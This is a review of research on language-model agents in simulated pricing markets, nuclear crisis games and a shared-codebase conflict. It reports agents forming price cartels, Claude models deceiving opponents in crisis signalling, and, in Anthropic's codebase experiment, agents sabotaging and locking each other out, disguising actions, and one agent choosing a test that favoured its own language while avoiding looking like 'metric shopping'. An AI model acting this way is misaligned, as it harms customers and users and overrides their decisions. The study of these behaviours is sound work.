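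Because a model that sets prices badly might charge too much by mistake, Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs. It needed its notes to do this reliably, finding the best price in 12 of 12 runs with them and 6 of 12 without them. Some later models also fail such a test. DeepSeek-V3 failed when *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tried to reproduce the study more cheaply, though DeepSeek-V3.1 was usable.

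Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt with two sellers, using 21 runs of 300 rounds for each version. The first told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second told it to consider risky or aggressive options and to remember that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. Under the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes went above it. Under the second, prices averaged 1.69 and profits were about 55% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach comparable profits.

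When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether pricing below a competitor would usually increase sales, it answered yes every time under either prompt, so the difference doesn't come from one prompt giving the model information it lacked. When the two sellers had different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

In theory, less patient sellers find it harder to keep prices high. But when Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the undercutting prompt stating that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed (1.685 against 1.689). The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

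The result also holds for a newer model, GPT-5.2, which averaged a price of 1.79 and a profit of 27.2 with the profitability prompt. That is about 70% of the way to the monopoly price but only 43% of the way to the monopoly profit, probably because sellers in some runs priced above the monopoly level and lost customers.

### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. In 221 of them, the wording was closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. These sentences were more common under the profitability prompt, which also produced the higher prices.

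To test whether writing about price wars affects an agent's prices, the researchers rewound the sessions to early rounds, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average than in the original session. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, it charged 0.038 less. Erasing the insights can't explain both changes, so the content of the plan must affect the price. But both changes are less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, and agents rarely mentioned price wars explicitly, so the aim of avoiding them is at most a contributing cause of the high prices.

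A seller may avoid cutting its price because it expects retaliation that would never come. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in the price data. When a rival's price was 1 cent lower, a seller with the profitability prompt charged about 0.1 cents less in the next round, and one with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.02 cents less. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments.

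GPT-4's responses to a rival's price cuts are small if they are meant as punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in this market a seller who cares only about this round's profit, and so has no interest in punishing anyone, would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 cents after a rival's 1-cent cut. GPT-4 responded by less than that. Even if the rival's price stayed down, the estimates for the profitability prompt imply a total response of only about 0.2 cents.

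### Four models in one market

Competing firms may well use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the market to four sellers and tested the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Reasoning was off or at its minimum. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. Profit gain is the same index as in the Q-learning studies.

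| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| **Four Gemini** | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| **Four GPT** | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| **Two Gemini, two GPT** | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
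| **Two Claude, two GPT** | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| **Two DeepSeek, two GPT** | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| **One of each** | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit gain doesn't always mean that sellers are competing. Four GPT sellers earned less than the Nash profit because they usually charged so much that customers left the market. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. In markets with four sellers, two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling in most runs.

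Gemini led prices up. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for about 30 rounds, and then both models almost stopped changing them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the Nash profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Because of these runs, customers in the all-Gemini markets were worse off on average than they would have been under a cartel.

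DeepSeek did most of the undercutting. It also opened high, at 2.74 on average, but in the first 30 rounds it responded to 63% of new undercuts by cutting its own price. Half of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts.

The models that followed Gemini earned more than Gemini. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profits. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In markets with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where the leader keeps the price up and its followers sell more by charging slightly less.

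The followers could keep their advantage because the leader rarely responded. After round 30, Gemini cut its price in only 22% of the rounds that followed a new undercut, and Claude in 18%. Neither rate is evidence that undercutting would start a price war.

Lee's evidence is weaker for the effects of particular mixtures than for differences between the models. Overall, the mixed markets weren't significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. Adding Gemini seemed to raise profits, but no effect in the two-model markets remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Larger models from the same companies might also behave differently.

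### When high prices break down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one feature of the market at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient models** | 22% |
| **Two short-sighted models** | about 0% |
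| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **One with less access to market data** | 7% |
| **One model, one Q-learning program** | 2% if the program had stopped learning, 8% if not |
| **A larger and a smaller model** | 21% |
| **Three patient models** | 36% |
| **Four patient models** | 11% |
| **Five patient models** | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, as the theory of repeated games predicts for differences in patience and information. A difference in model size didn't lower them, because the smaller model followed the price set by the larger one. Stating a time horizon in the goal had a large effect here, whereas a vaguer sentence about preferring earlier profit had no effect in Fish and colleagues' study.

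The rise with a third seller may partly come from how Keppo and colleagues measure prices. In the market used by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, the monopoly price is about 31% above the Nash price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. More sellers therefore leave more room for prices to rise above the Nash price, even though collusion should be harder to sustain.

The limit on the number of sellers also depends on the model. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the Nash price, close to Keppo and colleagues' 11%, but four Claude sellers charged 43% more. Four independent sellers would therefore be enough to keep prices competitive if they used DeepSeek, but not if they used Claude.

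Prompts can also lower prices, but the effect varies by model. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 priced above the Nash level in 98.7% of rounds under one prompt and 53.0% under a more competitive one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 99% of rounds under both. Most of the open models in the study priced below the Nash level.

### Sellers that can talk

Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are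 weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, because competing sellers of the same product would also end up charging the same price, though a lower one.

In the auctions described in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and each trade was priced at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The prompt told each agent to maximise its profit. Agents could send messages, but the prompt didn't suggest what to use them for. All 13 models, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, sometimes used messages to fix prices. Sellers agreed on minimum asking prices and took turns getting the best trades.

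OpenAI's o3 read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct was out of 10. The share of games rated at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36%. These shares depend on o3's judgement, and o3 was also one of the players it rated. Some of its ratings seem too high. In games where sellers couldn't message each other, it gave Claude Opus 4 a 9 for repeatedly agreeing with a buyer to trade at 52. A buyer and a seller agreeing on a price isn't a cartel, though other traders may have lost business. The prompt may also have encouraged misconduct by telling agents that they were only execution algorithms and that another system handled risk checks.

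### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run simulated vending machines for a year. In its Arena contests, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in one such contest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour.

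A contest in July 2026 shows how little an agreement may be worth. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest machine at the location. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished highest with $11,182, but that was its average in a separate test without competitors.)

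This is the prisoners' problem again, since nothing penalised Sol for breaking its promise. The contest rules may also have made betrayal more attractive. According to a system prompt quoted on the page *Andon Labs*, all but the most profitable agents in an earlier contest would be shut down. Under such a rule, a cartel that raises every agent's profit equally doesn't improve any agent's chance of survival. Sellers have more reason to keep a price agreement if they care about their own profit rather than their rank.

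### Fairness in a quantity game

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro played a version of this game. An agent that chooses quantity x earns x(15 − X), where X is the agents' total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could earn about 31.6 by alone switching to 5.625.

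Both agents started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75. The other followed, and by round five both were at 3.75, the best result for the pair. Yao and colleagues attribute this to fairness, which they found throughout the agents' written reasoning. They model each agent as if it maximised

own payoff + θ × other's payoff − (γ/2) × (difference in quantities)²

where θ is the weight on the other agent's payoff and γ is the weight on equal quantities. When one agent valued production much more than the other, cooperation suddenly gave way to selfish play. With more than two agents, cooperation also failed if they saw only the total output, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents care about how they compare with each other. But an agent that sees only a total also can't tell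 whom to reward or punish.

Other details fit fairness less well. When the researchers forced one agent's quantity up to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5 and returned to 3.75 after the first had made a large cut. The most profitable reply to 5.625 would have been about 4.7, so most of the increase came from the agent no longer holding back, and only the last 0.3 looks like punishment. An agent also raised its quantity to 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in round ten, but a player that valued fairness for its own sake would have no reason to abandon it in the last round.

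The prompts also affected the agents' behaviour. Agents told to consider only the current round played the Nash equilibrium. Agents simply told to maximise their total payoff changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on where they started. Yao and colleagues' example of the cooperative prompt comes from a related bidding game. It explains why both players would gain from lower bids and tells the agent to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. Cooperation under that prompt mostly shows that the model can follow a strategy it has been given.

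### Punishment, imitation or a shared starting point

High prices could persist because cutting them would bring punishment, because each seller copies the others, or because models with similar training start from the same high price and nothing prompts them to change it. Gemini's opening prices, all 3.00, point to the third explanation. Anthropic saw similar uniformity outside markets among 30 agents working on a game, 18 of which separately gave their branch of the code the same name.

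Tran and Yu's test separates these explanations better than price data can. They copy a market mid-run, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and let both versions continue with the same random numbers. If the sellers had been charging 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 in the next round has matched the whole cut, which is scored as a response of 1. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than the response of a seller maximising its current profit, and the forced cut doesn't increase the profit of the seller that made it.

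| Sellers | Response to a forced cut |
|---|---|
| **Seller that maximises current profit** | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| **Q-learning programs** | 1.30 |
| **Qwen3-8B, told to punish** | 1.72 |
| **Qwen3-8B, not told to punish** | 0.09 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 0.23 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 1.01 |

GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b used Fish and colleagues' prompts. Of the nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a forced price cut. But only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel, and it was unclear whether the forced cut was profitable. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never took part in one.

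A second test multiplies every amount of money by ten. Equilibrium prices, collusive or not, should also rise tenfold, so a seller's position between the Nash and monopoly prices should stay the same. Qwen3-8B's position fell from 186% to 98% of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. It apparently chose numbers that looked like reasonable prices, with little regard for the market. Fish and colleagues also varied the currency unit between runs, because they had no reason to think that language models would ignore it.

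Imitation is hard to separate from punishment because copying a rival's price cut makes the cut less profitable. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Those trained against a tit-for-tat rival learned to keep prices high but never to punish. Some of those trained against a rival that kept undercutting learned to match its cuts. Both groups could earn nearly monopoly profits when they played against copies of themselves, but only the models that had learned to match cuts made a 20% cut unprofitable, and even against them a 5% cut was still profitable. None of the models learned to start the longer price war that would have stopped the undercutting rival, except when the researchers forced such wars into the training.

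A forced price cut tests only one departure from the usual price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) notes that den Boer and colleagues could check every possible departure in a market with two prices, but that doing so is infeasible with 15. Language models can charge any price and respond to a long history, so no practical test can cover everything they might do. Forcing cuts of several sizes, on each seller in turn, would at least reveal cases where one seller punishes and the other doesn't.

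Researchers disagree about how much it matters why prices are high. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices hurt customers whatever process produces them, so regulators should measure prices. Tran and Yu argue that a cartel held together by punishment needs a different remedy from a market where the agents have misread their situation. Measuring prices is enough to establish the harm, but not to predict how long it will last. If nobody punishes undercutting, as in most of Lee's settled Gemini and Claude markets, a seller that tries a lower price can keep the extra customers, so high prices could fall as soon as one firm switches to a model that tries this.

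## Language models in simulated crises and conflicts over shared work

In the simulated markets, a seller that cut its price seldom faced retaliation. Threats and retaliation are central to crisis simulations, whose results have had far more press coverage. A less dramatic experiment, in which agents with incompatible instructions worked on the same software, may be closer to the conflicts that agents will actually have.

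### Twenty-one nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One power had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. The crises included a race for mineral deposits and a plot to overthrow a government.

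In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal, which declared what it would do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side whose action had the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores. A lead of five points won the game.

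Any action at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident. In an accident, the simulation replaced a side's chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only that side learned of the replacement.

The table shows how often each model reached four thresholds. Each model has 14 appearances because a game against itself counts as two. Tactical weapons are those aimed at military targets in the disputed area.

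| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column stands for one all-out war by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose its war, but GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Payne reports this, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to that claim and points out that accidents could only make an action more severe. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, so they may have raised some of the other percentages too.

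Another reason the second column may be too high is that it seems to cover every action scored at 450 or more. Two of those actions, scored at 850 and 950, are threats of all-out attack in which nobody fires a weapon.

### What happened in 95% of games

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95% of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the same figure to signalling in its headline and quoted Payne applying it to tactical strikes.

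Both sides signalled in 20 of the paper's 21 games (95%), and at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in the same number. The game without tactical use must be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, since neither side went beyond signalling in that game.

The press figure is therefore accurate, but it counts games rather than decisions, and a game counts if either side strikes even once in up to 40 turns. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or something more severe in at most 11% of its actions. Axios also wrote that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. That is wrong for GPT-5.2, which crossed the threshold in only nine of its 14 appearances.

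### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |
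| **GPT-5.2** | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |

GPT-5.2 won none of its six games without a deadline and 75% of its eight games with one. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In one race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical strike and won.

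This looks like the last-round defections in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, the two groups of games also had different storylines. In one deadline scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would not. In another, they read that defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership and that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story.

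Two details suggest that the deadline mattered. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in both of its games in the race for minerals, even though nobody's survival was at stake. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced. A good next test would be to run the same scenario with and without a deadline, changing nothing else. A developer who tests an agent only in open-ended situations could easily miss a change this large.

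### Threats that rarely made anyone back down

Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, his summary of the study, that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, 25% is the rate after any action at the nuclear level, including mere announcements. For tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (four cases out of 28) in another. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them, about the same rate as after nuclear actions in general.

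These low rates don't show that the threats had no effect. An opponent that was about to escalate but stayed where it was has been deterred, yet it counts as a failure here. *AI Arms and Influence* also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they did so in 10% of turns, a rate of 25% after threats would mean that threats worked fairly well, but if they did so in 40% of turns, it would mean that threats made matters worse.

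The models often reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving ground. These ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices.

Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they saw every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules offer a simpler explanation. A concession scored lower than almost any move the opponent might make, so the side that conceded usually lost territory. Each side gained whatever territory the other lost, so the two had little to bargain over except the damage to their armies. The scenarios also described backing down as a disaster.

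Unlike a crash in chicken, all-out war in the simulation didn't have to hurt both sides. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack in the same turn. In the two games where the accident rule turned GPT-5.2's action into all-out war, Gemini was annihilated. A player that took such risks was therefore mainly risking its opponent's destruction, whereas Schelling's "threats that leave something to chance" endanger both sides.

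### Signals, reputation and credibility

In Payne's simulation, each model saw its opponent's signal one turn late, together with the action the signal was supposed to announce. A signal about the current turn therefore came too late to work as a commitment. It could only add to the sender's record of honesty or dishonesty, although threats about later turns could still influence the opponent.

Claude appears to have used this record to deceive. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they scored below 200, but went beyond them 70% of the time when they scored between 200 and 500. Random mismatches would produce part of this pattern, because sorting turns by the severity of the action puts the turns where Claude exceeded its signal in the severe group. But in a passage Payne quotes, Claude also explained one attack by writing that its opponent expected restraint and that the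 escalation "exploits that miscalculation". At least some of the deception was therefore probably deliberate.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2, which Payne describes as turning a reputation for restraint into a weapon. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then struck Gemini on the nineteenth. A selfish player would do the same in the model of Kreps and colleagues, where it gains by imitating a cooperator until near the end. Yet GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical strikes on the nineteenth turn and then chose that action. Gemini was surprised because it had learned to ignore GPT-5.2's warnings. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this.

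The paper's claim that high credibility sped up conflict depends on a few games between copies:

| | Rated each other's credibility | First reached the nuclear level | Game ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two Claudes** | High | Turn 4 | Turn 7 |
| **Two GPT-5.2s** | High | Turn 6 | Turn 40 |
| **Two Geminis** | Low | Turn 1 | Turn 9 |

(The paper describes the Claude game as reaching nuclear use by turn 4. But the same column gives turn 6 for GPT-5.2, which used no nuclear weapons in that game, so it probably records the first nuclear signal.)

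Credibility doesn't predict the length of these games. The two pairs with high credibility had the shortest game and the longest, and the pair with low credibility went nuclear first. What the players were credible about seems to matter more. GPT-5.2's opponents believed that it would show restraint, and in games against other models this reputation for keeping peaceful promises encouraged them to escalate instead of deterring them.

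### Do the models escalate, or does the game?

Concern about escalation began with older models. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models act for invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues had similar results with 12 newer models. Researchers now mostly disagree about the cause.

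Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave. Payne largely agrees on that point and calls his subject "machine psychology".

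League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that escalation may come from the goals a game sets. They had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and choose their own goals. The states avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. The models also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so the goal isn't the only difference from Payne's simulation.

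Payne already answers part of this criticism. All three models had the same Cold War background and played both sides, yet they behaved very differently, so the background can't have determined their behaviour. This is a good reply to the charge that the models were only acting out history, but it doesn't show how they would have behaved under rules that rewarded a settlement.

GPT-5.2 took part in two experiments with single decisions. In one, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a response in 76 escalation scenarios written by experts, with no score and no opponent. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only about four percentage points when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike.

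The prompt in Touchent's experiment (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026) said that the leadership expected to win. It was the last round, the other side had no nuclear weapons, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs of each scenario, including the one in which it was about to win anyway. The contrast supports League and Dawson, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

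Goals only partly explain these results. Under the same rules, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. The payoffs were identical, so the difference must come from what the model had learned. Answers can also vary without any change in the prompt. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

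Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay gave the models military doctrine and historical cases, and told them to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. He considers Payne's abstract scenarios a poor guide to real escalation. His own results may partly reflect the instruction to consider restraint.

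### Three agents, one codebase

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model were told to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a program that runs on a server), each in a different new language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed the agents for four hours in each episode and ran 120 episodes with each model.

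The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work, and quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, shut each other out of the system and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop or on some other way to settle the matter.
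- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted and that their colleagues were not hostile. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in.

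The 98% for Mythos 5 includes some episodes in which one agent first won by force, then undid the lockout before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic observes that its more capable models could use force more quickly, and that being better at carrying out a task didn't always make them better at coordinating.

### Is it chicken?

Each agent wants the others to give way, but if none does, they wreck the backend they are all supposed to improve. This is a three-player game of chicken, in which an agent that stays passive is swerving. Locking the others out is like disabling their cars, a move the usual game doesn't include.

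Whether the agents are really playing chicken depends on what they take their orders to mean. Suppose an agent values finishing the job in its own language at 1 and giving way at 0, and values a wrecked backend at −c. If we treat the other two agents as one opponent that presses on with probability p, pressing on is worth

(1 − p) − pc

which is more than 0 if p < 1 / (1 + c). If c is 9, the agent should press on only when it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the others will too. But an agent that cares only about completing its order fails equally whether it gives way or the backend breaks, so for this agent c is 0. Pressing on is then never worse than giving way, and the game isn't chicken at all.

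Users presumably care whether their backend works, so an agent that understands its user's wishes has a reason to stop fighting. One Mythos Preview agent worried about a fight that "makes prod unusable" (breaks the live system), but argued that this justified locking the others out. Wanting to avoid such damage can thus lead an agent to give way or, if it can, to force the others out.

In some truces, the agents asked a human, which returned the decision to the people whose orders conflicted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and agreed that the winner would keep the codebase. The contest works like the traffic light in chicken, except that the agents had to choose it themselves. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, and reminded itself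 to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

The losing agents then stopped following their users' instructions. Those users were probably better off than if the fight had continued, but nobody had asked them, and the winner had helped to choose the test. Cooperation among agents can harm the people they work for, just as it harmed customers in Anthropic's pricing game. Anthropic counts such a deal and a request for human help as the same outcome, so the truce rate alone doesn't show how often users kept control of the decision.

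All three agents in an episode were also copies of one model. An agent that stops and apologises may do well against copies that do the same, but lose to another company's agent that locks it out. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than the ones it tested.

### Room to give way

The two experiments differ in almost everything that theory treats as important for settling a conflict.

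| | Payne's crises | Anthropic's shared codebase |
|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | Territory, and in some scenarios survival | The language of a backend |
| **Time** | Up to 40 turns, or a deadline after 12 to 20 | Four hours |
| **Communication** | Statements that the opponent saw a turn later | Notes that the others could read and answer |
| **Giving way** | Usually lost territory | Left to the agents' judgement |
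| **Outside help** | None | Agents could ask for a human |

Payne's models never made a concession, while Mythos 5 nearly always made peace. This difference is unsurprising because Anthropic's agents had somebody to turn to and stopping didn't automatically count as defeat.

Being able to communicate isn't enough, though. When an accident made a model's action more severe, the model could have said so in its next public statement, and the prompt suggested considering this. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. Opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression, much as Anthropic's agents first mistook conflicting orders for sabotage. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could also leave each other notes but usually failed to reach a truce.

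None of the models in Payne's simulation appears in Anthropic's results, so the contrast could come from the models as much as from the rules. Testing Mythos 5 in Payne's crises would help separate the two, especially if the game also let the sides end a crisis on terms both preferred to fighting on. If Mythos 5 still made no concessions, the rules of the original game would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

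## Evidence from real markets

Researchers can't rerun a real market with one rule changed, as they can with a simulated one, and they usually have little more than a record of prices. They often don't know which firms use pricing software, and the firms that use it may differ from the others in ways that also affect their prices.

### Finding the petrol stations that had software

Petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a government office since 2013, so that drivers can look up the cheapest fuel nearby. Pricing software for stations became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues used the price records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study how the software affected stations' margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price.

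No public list shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the colleagues, Clark and Ershov, summarize the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to the local weather. For each of the four measures, a statistical test picks the week that best divides the station's record into "before" and "after" periods. For example, if a station changed its price about five times a day until mid-June 2017 and about nine times a day afterward, the test would pick mid-June.

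A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four measures had their clearest break within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software went on general sale.

### Stations that choose to adopt

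Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. A station might buy software because its margins are falling, or because it has an ambitious manager who would have raised profits anyway. To address this, Assad and colleagues used adoption across the station's brand. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology, so a station is more likely to adopt the software if its brand is promoting it, whatever is happening locally. The researchers couldn't observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

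Suppose that stations of a keen brand are 40 percentage points more likely to adopt than similar stations of other brands, and that their margins rise by 6% more. If the software is the only reason for the difference, the stations that adopted because of their brand must have gained 6 / 0.4 = 15%. (The 40 and the 6 are invented, but 15% is roughly the effect that Assad and colleagues found.)

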